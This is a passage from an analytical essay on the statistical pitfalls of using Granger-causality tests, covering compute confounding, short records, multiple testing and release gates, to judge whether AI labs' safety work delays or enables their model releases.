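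Anderson and colleagues also prove that a small amount of noise causes only a small distortion. The false improvement in the forecast shrinks roughly with the square of the noise variance once that variance is small. In the table, it falls from 0.33 to 0.09 and then to less than 0.01. An analyst could therefore use imperfect compute data, but it would have to be much better than any now public.

### Omitted-variable bias

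Economists call the error in these coefficients omitted-variable bias. For a model that leaves out compute, or part of it,

estimated coefficient = b + γδ,

where b is the real effect of safety effort on releases and γ is the effect of compute on releases. The last term, δ, is the amount by which the compute shock tends to rise with each unit of safety effort, given whatever else the model includes. In the example, b is 0 and γ is 1, while δ is 0.8 with no control and 0.67 with the noisy one.

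The same bias can hide a real effect. Suppose each unit of safety effort lowers next quarter's releases by 0.8, so that r(t) = c(t−2) − 0.8s(t−1) + v(t). Without compute in the model, the estimated coefficient is −0.8 + 0.8 = 0, and the test detects no effect. If the real effect is −0.5, the estimate is +0.3, and the analyst will wrongly conclude that safety work speeds up releases.

If extra compute increases both safety spending and capability releases, a poor control for compute makes safety spending appear to enable releases more, or delay them less, than it does. A negative coefficient is then more credible than a positive one, because the bias is upward. Both conclusions reverse if the lab responds to a sudden increase in chips by moving researchers from safety to training, because compute then raises releases while lowering safety effort.

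### How the delays determine the apparent direction

Suppose the lab in the example starts using new compute for training at once and gives some to its safety team later. The delays are then reversed:

s(t) = c(t−2) + u(t)
r(t) = c(t−1) + v(t)

Past safety effort no longer helps to forecast releases, but past releases reduce the error variance in forecasting safety effort from 1.25 to 0.75, again by 40 percent. The only change between the two versions is how long new compute takes to reach each team. The lab's attitude to safety is the same in both, though an analyst would probably conclude from this result that the lab expands its safety work in response to each strong model.

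The problem also occurs in more complex cases than this example. In Shojaie and Fox's three-series simulation, where reversing two delays reversed the finding, each series also depended on its own two previous values, with coefficients of 0.5 and −0.8. Every Granger test includes the past of the predicted series, but that didn't prevent the false result.

*Testing Granger Non-Causality in Panels with Cross-Sectional Dependencies* (Minorics, Turkmen and colleagues, 2022) examines the case where a series W helps to forecast V, but V doesn't help to forecast W. It proves that, under standard assumptions, a hidden common cause can produce this one-way pattern only if it affects W before it affects V and has no memory, meaning that its value in one period doesn't influence its value in the next. This result seems at first to offer a way to recognize a hidden common cause.

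If the hidden cause has memory, meaning that its past values influence its present one, then past values of V contain information about the cause's present state that past values of W don't fully provide, so V will also help to forecast W. Minorics and colleagues discuss a textbook example in which the price of milk affects the price of butter quickly and the price of cheese slowly, since cheese takes longer to make. Butter prices could then seem to cause cheese prices. They point out that the example works only if the price of milk has no memory, and they suggest ignoring any relation that runs in both directions to reduce false findings.

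A lab's compute depends on how much it had in earlier periods, because it keeps its chips for years and signs contracts well in advance. If compute were the hidden cause of both safety effort and releases, each should help to forecast the other. Finding that only one forecasts the other would count against that explanation.

In practice this check is too weak to use. With the original delays, suppose 90 percent of each quarter's compute shock carries over to the next quarter and the total variance is still 1. Past safety effort then reduces the error variance in forecasting releases by 21 percent, while past releases reduce the error variance in forecasting safety effort by only 0.5 percent. Even a test of a single coefficient would need about 1,600 quarters of data to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the smaller improvement. The proof concerns exact independence, but an analyst with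 a few years of data can only report that a relation wasn't significant. The analyst would therefore find that safety effort precedes releases and not the reverse, even though compute caused that pattern.

Adding data from other labs doesn't remove a shock that all of them share. Minorics and colleagues' method for combining many units allows the labs' safety series to move together, and their release series to do the same. But it requires the unexplained part of each lab's safety effort to be independent of the unexplained part of every lab's releases. A worldwide chip shortage would violate this requirement by reducing both safety work and releases at every lab.

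### Safety share and safety amount

When the safety series itself consists of compute, a further problem arises from arithmetic. The amount of safety compute is the safety share multiplied by total compute, so

change in log amount = change in log share + change in log total.

If safety's share of compute stays at 6 percent while total compute quadruples, safety compute quadruples too. Anthropic spent $1.39 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2025 and $5.56 billion in the same quarter of 2026, according to the registration statement for its stock offering, which Gan cites. If 6 percent had gone to safety in both quarters, safety spending would have risen from about $83 million to $334 million without any decision about safety. These amounts are illustrative, since the published 6 percent is a share of research and development compute in a single week.

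The share and the amount can move in opposite directions. If total compute quadruples and the share falls from 6 to 3 percent, the amount doubles.

Whether to test the amount of safety compute or its share depends on the claim. The amount is usually better for the enabling explanation, because a safety team needs a certain amount of compute to finish its tests or train a safeguard, however much the rest of the lab uses. The share suits claims about priorities and proposals such as a minimum safety share.

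Even in theoretical models, the choice between share and amount isn't obvious. In Gan's main model, safety knowledge grows with the share, so a lab that keeps its share constant learns no faster when its compute quadruples. Gan lists this as a modeling choice that affects the results, and also examines a version in which learning depends on the amount.

With a good control for total compute, the statistical result doesn't depend on the choice. If the models use logarithms and include the same lags of both series, then

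b × log amount + g × log total = b × log share + (b + g) × log total.

The two versions make identical forecasts, and the F test on b gives the same result in both. Only the coefficient on total compute differs. The choice affects the test when total compute is missing, has fewer lags than the safety series, or comes from a different estimate than the one used to calculate the amount. In those cases the share is safer, because growth in total compute doesn't automatically raise it.

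Compute shocks can still affect the safety share. A lab that opens a data center might use it first for a training run and only later for safety work. The share would then fall just before the lab released a stronger model, and a test without a compute control would make it look as if cutting safety work speeds up releases.

### The source of extra safety compute

Controlling for total compute shows what happens when a lab does more safety work with the same total. In Gan's model, the expected result still depends on whether the extra safety compute is taken from serving customers, which leaves capability dates unchanged, or from capability research, which delays them. The model's lab takes 18 months at full speed to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top experts. If it raises its safety share from 5 to 10 percent for that whole period by cutting capability research,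 Gan's formulas imply that it finishes about 0.6 months late.

A delay of about 18 days would be hard to detect in quarterly data. The delay also grows from almost nothing for the early models to its largest for the last one, so there is no single lag at which the effect should appear.

Compute growth shortens the delay caused by cutting research. A lab that halves its research share finishes 4.1 months late if compute doubles every six months, and 7.5 months late if compute doesn't grow. The slower lab makes up part of the delay because it has more compute by the time it reaches the later stages. The standard control doesn't account for this, because it adds compute as a separate term and so assumes that a given amount of safety work has the same effect however fast compute grows. An analyst could let the effect vary by adding the product of the two series, but that requires still more coefficients.

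If a lab takes some of its extra safety compute from customers and some from capability research, the estimated effect will be an average of zero, for the compute taken from customers, and the delay caused by taking compute from research. The same test could therefore give different results for two labs just because one of them rations its customers' compute. Safety research that also improves capabilities would change the result too. Gan includes this possibility in some versions of the model, and in those versions the lab loses less time.

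To distinguish these cases, the analyst needs to know how the lab divides its compute among safety, capability research and customers. According to Gan, Anthropic's registration statement describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it plans "on a total basis rather than by individual workload." The statement does imply that paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of compute spending in 2025 and 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The remainder covers free users, internal use and all research, so these limits don't show whether additional safety work came at the expense of customers or of capability research.

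If figures for capability-research compute became available, controlling for them instead of total compute would be a mistake for most purposes. When a lab takes safety compute from capability research, the reduction in capability-research compute delays its models. A regression that holds capability-research compute fixed removes that delay from the estimate. In Gan's main model, the coefficient on safety would then be zero wherever the lab got its safety compute, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that a minimum safety share would never delay a release.

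Total compute could raise a milder version of the same problem. Gan assumes that total compute grows at a fixed rate regardless of what the lab does. But if safer models attract more customers, and the lab spends the added revenue on chips, then part of the enabling effect works through total compute, and controlling for total compute would hide that part. Including the control still seems better in a test over a few quarters, because labs commit to most of their compute long before they use it.

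### Methods that allow for hidden confounders

Since the compute data are so poor, an analyst might look for a method that doesn't need them. Some causal discovery methods, which infer causal relations from patterns of dependence in data, allow for unmeasured common causes. *Causal discovery for time series with latent confounders* (Reiser, 2022) reviews several of them and tests one, LPCMCI.

These methods test which series remain related after controlling for others, and rule out any causal structure that conflicts with the results. They produce a diagram in which an ordinary arrow from safety effort to releases means that safety effort affects releases, directly or through other series. A two-headed arrow means that neither affects the other and a hidden common cause links them. An arrow with a circle at its tail means that the data can't show whether the link reflects a real effect, a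 hidden common cause, or both.

For the two series in the example, the result would be an arrow with a circle. Time order rules out an effect of this quarter's releases on last quarter's safety effort, but it can't distinguish an effect of safety effort on releases from the influence of compute. The method avoids a false conclusion but leaves the analyst with the same possible explanations as before.

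It can do better if safety effort has some momentum of its own. Suppose half of each quarter's effort carries over to the next:

s(t) = 0.5s(t−1) + c(t−1) + u(t).

If safety effort affected releases one quarter later, effort from two quarters ago would also be correlated with releases, because it feeds into last quarter's effort. That correlation is absent if compute drives both series, because the shock that affects releases in quarter t occurs in quarter t−2, too late to affect safety effort in quarter t−2. A method such as LPCMCI can use the missing correlation to draw a two-headed arrow, which indicates a hidden common cause.

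The difference is hard to detect in a short record. If safety effort had a real effect as strong as the apparent one in the example, the correlation across two quarters would be about 0.34. An 80 percent chance of distinguishing that from zero would require about 64 quarters, or 16 years, of data. If compute shocks persist, as they probably do, the correlation appears under both explanations, so it can't distinguish between them and the circle on the arrow remains.

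Reiser's experiments suggest that these methods struggle even with long records. The experiments used 4,000 simulated systems, each with 11 series, three of them hidden, and 500 periods of data, which would be 125 years of quarterly records. LPCMCI did much better than random guessing but was still far from the best possible result. It was best at detecting the influence of a series on its own future, worse at detecting links within the same period, and worst at detecting lagged links from one series to another, which are the links a Granger test looks for.

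Other methods need stronger assumptions about the confounders. TS-LiNGAM, which infers direction from the shape of the random errors, tends to find one-way causation when the real cause is a hidden common one, according to work that Reiser cites. *Causal Lag Structure Discovery in Confounded Time Series via Orthogonalized Adaptive Estimation* (Tan, Zanoria and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, CD-NOTS, that allows hidden confounders as long as each is a smooth function of time. That would cover steady fourfold growth in compute, but not a data center that opens early.

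Tan and colleagues' own method, ORACLE-VARX, corrects only for confounders the analyst has measured. It uses machine learning to predict each series from the confounders, subtracts the predictions, and tests what remains for lagged relations. This removes nonlinear effects that an ordinary regression would miss, such as compute that helps a lab a lot at first and less later. On simulated data with such confounders, 4.7 percent of the links it reported were false, compared with 12.9 percent for a standard VAR. The simulation had thousands of periods and exact confounder values, neither of which is available for any AI lab.

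For a single lab, it is more practical to calculate how inaccurate the compute data would have to be to explain the result. Suppose an analyst includes a compute estimate at the right lag and still finds a coefficient of 0.3 on safety effort. If the other values match the constructed example, noise with a variance of 0.12 in the compute estimate would produce that coefficient even if safety effort had no effect. The typical error would then be only about a third as large as a typical compute shock. Unless the analyst can show that the estimate is more accurate than that, compute alone could explain the result.

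## Short records, irregular dates and too many choices

Adding a control for compute uses up degrees of freedom, and a young AI lab has few to spare. In a test of two safety lags at the 5 percent level, those lags must remove at least

1 − 0.05^(2/m)

of the error variance left by the restricted model, where m is the degrees of freedom in the full model. The table applies this formula to records of different lengths.

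| Record for one lab | m | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 quarters | 8 | 53% |
| 16 quarters, with two compute lags | 6 | 63% |
| 23 months | 15 | 33% |
| 48 months | 40 | 14% |
| 48 months, with two compute lags | 38 | 15% |

Over four years, monthly data provide 48 observations and quarterly data only 16, but two monthly lags cover only two months. If safety hiring takes up to half a year to affect a release, the monthly model needs six lags of each series, and the safety lags then have to remove 34 percent of the error variance for a significant result. The two-week disclosures proposed for labs would supply 48 observations in under two years, but they would need even more lags to cover the same delay.

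### What a non-significant result is worth

The thresholds in the table apply to the reduction measured in the sample, which can by chance be larger or smaller than the true reduction. If safety hiring truly removes 20 percent of the error variance, the test detects this about 20 percent of the time with 16 quarters of data. With 48 months of data and an effect of the same size, it does so about 79 percent of the time. The quarterly test would miss even a 40 percent reduction more than half the time. These figures assume normally distributed errors and treat the F test as exact.

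If an analyst initially thinks "no effect" and "a 20 percent effect" are equally likely, a non-significant result from 16 quarters should raise their confidence in "no effect" from 50 percent to only 54 percent. Such a result has a 95 percent probability if there is no effect and an 80 percent probability if there is a 20 percent effect. The same result from 48 months would raise the analyst's confidence to about 82 percent.

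Significant results from short records are also misleading. With 16 quarters of data, only reductions of at least 53 percent count as significant, so if the true reduction is 20 percent, every significant result overstates it by a factor of more than 2.5.

### Forty-eight tests of one question

An analyst could measure safety effort by job postings, headcount or compute, and releases by counts or capability scores. The analyst could then test each pair of measures with one, two, three or four lags, in either direction, which makes 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 48 tests. If safety effort and releases are unrelated, each test has a 5 percent chance of a false positive, so the analyst should expect 48 × 0.05 = 2.4 false positives.

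If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 91 percent. The real chance is lower because the tests share data, which also means false positives tend to cluster. If safety postings happen to rise before two major releases, the test may well be significant with two, three and four lags. An analyst could easily mistake these results for three separate confirmations of one finding.

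An analyst who also tries both differencing and detrending, each with and without a compute control, has 192 tests and should expect 9.6 false positives. This doesn't require any dishonesty, since someone who finds nothing with headcount may conclude that job postings are the better measure and try those next.

One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 48 tests, the level becomes about 0.001. To reach that level with 16 quarters and two lags, the safety series would have to reduce the error variance by 82 percent. It is usually better to name one main test in advance and treat the other 47 as exploratory.

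### Overfitted lags

How often an information criterion chooses too many lags depends on the length of the record. Suppose that two lags of each series are enough and the analyst uses AIC to decide whether to add a third. For a single equation with T rows, where m is the degrees of freedom of the three-lag model, AIC wrongly adds the third lag with probability

e^(−2m/T).

With 16 quarters, T is 12 and m is 5, so the probability of this mistake is 43 percent for AIC. It is 36 percent for BIC. With 48 months, the probabilities fall to 19 percent for AIC and 4 percent for BIC. Bruns and Stern explain that with few degrees of freedom, the estimated error variance changes a great deal from sample to sample, and the penalty for extra lags is not adjusted for this.

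Extra lags can produce false findings. Bruns and Stern simulated pairs of series in which X influenced Y, Y never influenced X, and the true number of lags was three. Most series had between 30 and 80 observations. For each pair, they used AIC or BIC to select a number of lags from one to five, then ran the Toda and Yamamoto test. AIC often selected more than three lags, and the p-values for the nonexistent influence of Y on X tended to fall as the number of lags rose. In the smallest samples, false positives were too common even with the correct number of lags.

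In another set of simulations, simulated researchers believed the false theory that Y influences X. Each ran one model chosen by AIC and one chosen by BIC, and published the more significant result. Depending on the simulation, between 0 and 100 percent of them also kept drawing new data until they found a p-value below 0.05, as someone might by switching to another country or period. When all of them did this, every published test supported the false theory.

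Bruns and Stern (2019), in *Lag length selection and p-hacking in Granger causality testing*, use "p-hacking" to mean selecting results because they are statistically significant. A researcher studying AI could do this by switching from Anthropic to OpenAI, or by starting the record in 2024 instead of 2023, to get a significant result.

### Energy use and economic output

Economists have tested the link between energy use and economic output so many times that the effect of these choices is visible. The two rise together, and the direction of influence matters for climate policy because limits on energy could reduce output if energy drives growth. Bruns, Gross and Stern (2014), in *Is there really Granger Causality between Energy Use and Output?*, collected more than 500 papers on the question. They kept 72 that met their standards and reported enough detail, which gave them 568 tests of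 whether energy use predicts output and 574 of the reverse.

They converted each p-value to a z-score, which rises as the p-value falls. A p-value of 0.5 becomes a score of 0, and a p-value of 0.05 becomes 1.65. If the series were unrelated and researchers reported every test, the scores would average about 0. The actual averages were 1.05 for tests of whether energy predicts output and 1.15 for tests of whether output predicts energy, far more than chance would explain.

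A real relation should become more significant as the degrees of freedom increase, because a longer record makes it easier to detect. Bruns and colleagues found that longer records had no significant effect on the scores, but each degree of freedom used for lags and other terms raised the average score by about 0.07 in tests from energy to output and 0.04 in tests from output to energy. After accounting for this and for studies that had first screened their data for cointegration, they found no genuine effect in either direction across the literature as a whole.

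Bruns and Stern later looked at the 23 studies that used the Toda and Yamamoto procedure. The share of significant results was highest where the degrees of freedom were fewest.

| Control series | Tests in each direction | Median degrees of freedom | Median lags | Significant, energy to output | Significant, output to energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 35 | 1 | 20% | 27% |
| Capital and labor | 41 | 14 | 3 | 49% | 46% |
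| Other | 19 | 21 | 1 | 11% | 37% |

Each additional lag was associated with a z-score about 0.75 higher, enough to turn a p-value of 0.16 into 0.04. The typical study that included capital and labor had 14 degrees of freedom, more than an analyst would have with 16 quarters of data on an AI lab.

When Bruns and colleagues looked only at models that included energy prices, however, tests of whether output predicts energy use did become more significant as the degrees of freedom increased. This held for several versions of the Granger test. The result makes economic sense, because demand for energy depends on both income and price. Leaving prices out may have hidden some of the effect of income. Controlling for prices revealed no effect of energy use on output.

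In July 2017, Stern published a blog post titled "Error in 2014 Energy Journal Paper", which is worth checking before using the 2014 article's exact coefficients. Bruns and Stern also found no evidence of a genuine relation in their 2019 article, which supports the 2014 article's main negative result, although the two articles draw on much of the same literature.

A lack of evidence that energy use affects output is surprising, because factories and transport can't run without energy. Stern, in *Does Energy Consumption Drive Economic Growth?*, suggests two reasons why the effect might be hard to detect. It is probably much smaller than the effect of output on energy use. Also, some shocks that reduce energy use reduce output while others increase it, so their effects cancel out in most models.

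An AI lab might hire safety staff in one year to build a safeguard that lets it release a model, and in another year to run tests that hold a model back. The average effect of safety hiring on releases could then be zero, even though the hiring affected releases in both years. More data would not solve this unless the analyst could separate the two kinds of hiring.

Granger test results can be unstable even with a long record. *Causality Between Energy and Output in the Long-Run* applied the tests to 150 years of Swedish data and found that the results were very sensitive to how variables were defined, the other variables included, the years covered and whether the tests allowed for structural breaks.

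### Sunspots as a placebo

Readers could reject the finding that US output causes sunspots because they knew it was impossible. An analyst of AI labs can check a method by testing for relations known to be impossible. Before testing the safety series, the analyst replaces it with many unrelated series of about the same smoothness and length, and runs the planned test on each. About 5 percent of these placebo tests should be significant at the 5 percent level. If 15 percent are, the p-values are too small, and the analyst needs to correct the method before using it on safety effort.

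### Yearly budgets and dated releases

Companies set budgets and publish accounts by the year or quarter, but they release models on particular days. Shojaie and Fox warn that causal effects may be impossible to identify when the time between measurements is longer than the effects take to occur. Averaging data over time can also make influence seem to run in the wrong direction.

In this constructed example, a lab's safety effort changes each month by a random amount with a variance of 1. Every December the lab releases a model whose capability score equals the lab's safety effort in November. Releases never affect safety effort. An outside analyst sees each December score and each year's average safety effort, and runs a Granger test on the yearly changes with one lag of each series.

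Adding past safety effort to a forecast of releases reduces the error variance by only 0.02 percent, while adding past releases to a forecast of safety effort reduces it by 19 percent. The analyst would conclude that the lab adjusts its safety work in response to its models, which is the opposite of what happens.

This happens because a yearly average hides the level at the end of the year. If the lab expanded its safety work rapidly in the autumn, the year's average would still be fairly low, but the next year would start from a high level. The December release reflects the level in November, so it contains more recent information about safety effort than the budget does. The release therefore helps forecast the next budget without influencing it.

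If other factors also affect the scores, the result looks like feedback between safety effort and releases. For example, with random noise of variance 4 in each score, past safety effort improves the forecast of releases by 2.3 percent, and past releases improve the forecast of safety effort by 7.6 percent. With monthly figures for safety effort, the analyst could see that each release followed the effort of the month before.

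Dividing a yearly budget into 12 equal parts doesn't show how much the lab spent each month. Every change in safety effort would appear to happen in January, whenever the lab actually made it. Drawing a smooth curve through the yearly figures is no better, because the estimates for earlier months would depend on later budgets.

### Models for counts and dates

Monthly data reduce the averaging problem, but most labs release no major model in most months. A Poisson regression, a standard model for counts, suits such data better than a linear one. It estimates λ(t), the expected number of releases in month t, from

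ln λ(t) = a + b₁s(t−1) + b₂s(t−2) + c₁y(t−1) + c₂y(t−2),

where s is the change in safety staff in tens of people, as in the worked example, and y is the number of releases. Because the model forecasts the logarithm, λ can never be negative. To test for Granger causality, the analyst fits the model with and without the two safety terms and compares how probable each version makes the observed releases.

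Suppose a lab normally releases 0.25 models a month and b₁ is −0.3. If it hires ten more safety staff than usual one month, the expected number of releases the next month falls to 0.25 × e^(−0.3) ≈ 0.19, and the chance of at least one release falls from 22 to 17 percent.

Event-rate models use the dates themselves and don't need months at all. In a Hawkes model, named after the statistician Alan Hawkes, each event changes the rate of later events, and the change fades with time. Seismologists use such models for earthquakes and their aftershocks. For an AI lab, the release rate on day t could be

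λ(t) = μ + the sum of g(t − past release dates) + the sum of h(t − past safety dates),

where μ is the normal rate, g is the effect of an earlier release, and h is the effect of a dated safety event, such as the start of a new round of testing. If h is zero at every delay, safety events don't Granger-cause releases.

The basic Hawkes model can't represent a delay because it allows events only to raise the rate. A common solution is to model the logarithm of the rate, which lets events lower it too. For example, a safety event might multiply a normal rate of 0.25 releases a month by e^(−0.7) at first, with the exponent then shrinking toward zero. If the rate drops to 0.12 on the day of the event, recovers to 0.19 after two months and reaches 0.24 after six, the lab would release about 0.3 fewer models in total. If the safety event only postpones a release, the rate also has to rise above normal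 later, which requires another term.

Exact dates help with timing, but the analyst still has few releases to work with. Suppose a lab has released 16 major models, and half of its history falls in periods following bursts of safety hiring. If releases occur at random, the difference is significant at the 5 percent level only when at least 13 of the 16 fall in those periods or at least 13 fall outside them, which means one release rate must be more than four times the other. A lab that spaces its releases evenly would be easier to analyze, but only if the model accounted for that spacing.

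### Combining several labs

Another way to get more data is to combine labs in a panel, a dataset that follows several units over the same dates. Sixteen quarters from each of five labs give 65 usable rows. If each lab has its own constant but all five share the same lag coefficients, the full model has nine coefficients and leaves 56 degrees of freedom. The safety lags then have to remove only 10 percent of the error variance, compared with 53 percent for one lab.

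That calculation treats the five labs as independent, which they aren't. They buy chips from many of the same suppliers, compete for the same researchers and respond to one another's releases. Suppose that the safety series of any two labs have a correlation of 0.7, and so do the parts of their release series that the model doesn't explain. The variance of the pooled estimate is then larger by a factor of

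1 + 4 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 3.

Five labs therefore provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. If an analyst ignores the correlation, the standard errors will be much too small, and a nominal 5 percent test of one coefficient will give a false positive about 25 percent of the time.

The most widely used panel version of the Granger test, which Dumitrescu and Hurlin published in 2011, assumes that the members of the panel are independent. As Minorics and colleagues describe it, the test calculates a statistic for each member, averages these statistics, and compares the average with what chance would produce under that assumption. Dumitrescu and Hurlin also proposed a version that resamples blocks of the data to allow for dependence, but said it required a great deal of computing.

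Minorics and colleagues instead combine the p-values. In one version of their method, the analyst takes the median of the labs' p-values and doubles it. If five labs have p-values of 0.01, 0.04, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.60, the combined p-value is 0.40, so one strong result and one borderline result aren't enough. For a combined p-value below 0.05, at least three of the five labs would need p-values below 0.025. The method therefore suits a claim that the same relation holds at nearly every lab.

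On COVID-19 data from many countries and regions, the method correctly found that confirmed cases predict deaths, while the leading existing methods failed to recover the true relation. But the method needs an accurate p-value for each country, and the theory guarantees this only for long series. If the p-values are too small because each lab has only 16 quarters of data and the model uses too many lags, doubling their median doesn't correct them. It also doesn't remove the effect of a shock, such as the chip shortage in the earlier example, that affects one lab's safety work and another's releases.

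An analyst can remove some shared shocks by giving each quarter its own constant, the same for every lab. In the five-lab panel, this uses 12 more degrees of freedom and raises the required reduction only from 10 to 13 percent. The method works if a shock affects all the labs equally. But a chip shortage will hurt a lab that rents its computers more than one that makes its own chips, and the constants don't remove that difference.

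A panel also needs the same measure of safety effort for every lab. One lab's compute share, another's job postings and a third's published papers don't meet that requirement, even if the analyst puts all three on the same scale. The most feasible panel today is probably Anthropic's and OpenAI's job postings, which would at best double the data from a single lab.

### Choices to fix in writing

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan for an analysis before seeing the results. It lets readers distinguish one planned test from the best of 48, though it doesn't make a short record longer. Release dates are already public, so nobody can write a fully blind plan for past releases. An analyst can come closer by having someone who doesn't know the study's purpose classify the job postings, or by testing only releases that happen after the plan is published.

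For one lab, the plan should specify:

1. The main claim and its direction, for example that extra safety hiring delays general releases, with the reverse test as a secondary analysis.
2. The safety measure, the source and date of the data, and the rule for deciding which postings or projects count as safety work.
3. The release measure, including the minimum gain that counts as a major release and whether the date is that of preview or general access.
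4. The first and last dates of the record, the length of each period, and the date of any structural break.
5. The treatment of trends, such as differencing the logarithm of headcount.
6. The compute series and the number of its lags.
7. The number of safety lags, with a reason based on how long the work takes to affect a release.
8. The statistical model, the significance level and the method of calculating the p-value.
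9. The rule for unusual periods, such as a quarter in which a government suspends a model.
10. The smallest effect that would matter, the chance of detecting it with the available record, and what the analyst will conclude if the test is not significant.

The last item may show that the test isn't worth running yet. If a plan based on 16 quarters gives a 20 percent chance of detecting the effect of interest, the analyst can wait for more data or choose a different design. An analyst who goes ahead may later have to change the plan, perhaps because the lab changes how it advertises jobs. The analyst should then report the planned test first, if it is still possible, and label the revised one as exploratory.

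## When plans and release rules fix the order of events

A longer record and a preregistered test protect against chance findings, but they can't correct for a lab's schedule. Labs plan releases months ahead and schedule safety work around them, and some require certain tests before a launch. In both cases, safety effort comes before the release, so it may predict releases very well even if it has no effect on them.

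### Safety work in anticipation of a launch

Suppose a lab decides in January to launch a model in June. It hires 20 evaluators in March, they test the model in April and May, and the launch goes ahead as planned. The hiring came three months before the release, but the lab hired the evaluators because it had already planned the release. If it had dropped the launch in February, it wouldn't have hired anyone.

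This is a form of the response explanation in which the lab responds to a release that hasn't happened yet. Granger's assumption that the future can't cause the past still holds, because the January plan led to the hiring. Algebraically, the plan is a hidden common cause, like unmeasured compute. But outsiders can estimate a lab's compute, while they may see no public trace of a launch plan until the lab announces the model.

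The misleading result gets stronger the more closely a lab keeps to its plans. In a constructed example, a lab plans major launches for random quarters, one in four on average, and always hires temporary evaluators in the quarter before. It cancels some launches for commercial reasons, and the evaluators don't influence which ones. If 60 percent of the planned launches go ahead, knowing last quarter's hiring reduces the error variance in forecasting releases by 53 percent. If 90 percent go ahead, the reduction is 87 percent.

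An unreleased model can also prompt safety work before the lab has chosen a launch date. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had developed two successors to Mythos 5 and that its staff were already using the more capable one heavily. If Anthropic hired safety researchers that month because of what it saw in that model, the hiring would come after the model but before its release. An outside analyst who sees only the release would think the hiring came before the model.

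OpenAI added monitoring for Astra before releasing the model, but it did so in response to the model itself. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and then required monitoring whenever the model used tools. On September 1, the company announced that Astra was nearly ready.

### Signs that a release depends on safety work

An analyst can learn the most when something goes off schedule. Suppose the evaluators hired in March need three weeks longer than planned. If the lab launches in June anyway, with some tests unfinished, the launch didn't depend on completing them, whereas a three-week delay to the launch would show that it did. Similarly, if the lab finishes a safeguard a month early and then brings the launch forward, it was probably waiting for that safeguard.

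A change in the launch date gives weaker evidence. If the lab postpones the launch until September for commercial reasons and the evaluators start three months later than planned, the timing of the safety work clearly depends on the launch plan. But the lab might still refuse to launch without that work.

To use such cases, the analyst needs documents written before the outcome that give the planned launch date, the planned testing period and the reason for each change. Anthropic publishes similar records for safety goals, but not for launches. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes a goal from February 2026 to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. The method had to match or beat the combined findings of everyone in the company's bug bounty program by January 1, 2027, and Anthropic met the goal 87 days early. The goal didn't name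 a launch, so outsiders can't check whether finishing early brought one forward.

A case now in progress may be more informative. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the release of its latest model by six weeks to allow time for stronger safeguards (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had held back some launches until it could improve its misuse classifiers, and that the new delay could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January."

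Six weeks from the announcement is January 11, 2027. If the safeguards fall short and the launch slips again, or if they are ready early and the model comes out sooner, that would be good evidence that the release depends on the safety work. A launch on time would be harder to interpret, because Anthropic might also have chosen the date for other reasons.

Anthropic's own explanation is useful evidence, but the company has reasons to emphasize safety. As Johnson notes, Amodei suggested the pause was meant to nudge competitors toward calling for a larger halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also describes attracting staff and influencing other companies by being known for responsible practices.

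### Release gates

A release gate is a rule that a lab must finish certain safety work before it releases a model. Evaluation spending therefore precedes every release that the gate covers. If the lab spends heavily on evaluation only when a release is near, spending will predict releases very well in a Granger test. That result doesn't show whether more spending would speed up or delay the next release.

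In a constructed example, a lab can release a model once both its product team and its evaluators have finished:

release week = the larger of product weeks and (person-weeks of tests / evaluators).

The product team needs five weeks, and the planned tests take 120 person-weeks.

| Evaluators | Person-weeks of tests | Weeks of testing | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 120 | 6 | Week 6 |
| 30 | 120 | 4 | Week 5 |
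| 40 | 120 | 3 | Week 5 |
| 30 | 240 | 8 | Week 8 |

Increasing the team from 20 evaluators to 30 brings the release forward by a week. Adding another ten makes no difference, because the product team still needs five weeks. But if the first ten added propose new tests that double the workload, the release slips to week 8. Testing precedes the release in every row, and the four cases could look identical in quarterly data.

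Some steps before release take a fixed amount of time. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the US government new models 30 days before general release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. A lab that complied could not shorten the 30 days by hiring more evaluation staff.

### The wording of the labs' frameworks

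Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the High capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. For a model that reaches the Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. An internal group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

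Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar rule. Under the September 2025 version, the company reviews a safety case (a structured argument that the risks are acceptable) before it releases a model externally if the model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels. That version also extended the reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach the critical capability levels for AI research.

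GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. But the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 promises a delay in only two situations. Both concern models that cross its threshold for automated AI research, which roughly means that they could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or have dramatically sped up AI progress.

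In the first situation, Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic hasn't yet matched. Under the policy, Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

Under the current policy, much of the published safety work also follows a regular schedule. Anthropic issues a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each release. Suppose it published one every four months and released models at random dates in between. Every release would follow one report and precede another, each by less than four months, so the order would give no evidence about whether reports and releases influenced each other. The policy requires a separate analysis when Anthropic publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has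 already analyzed. For some riskier models used internally, Anthropic has 30 days after it identifies the increased risk to publish an analysis, so the analysis can appear after the model is in use.

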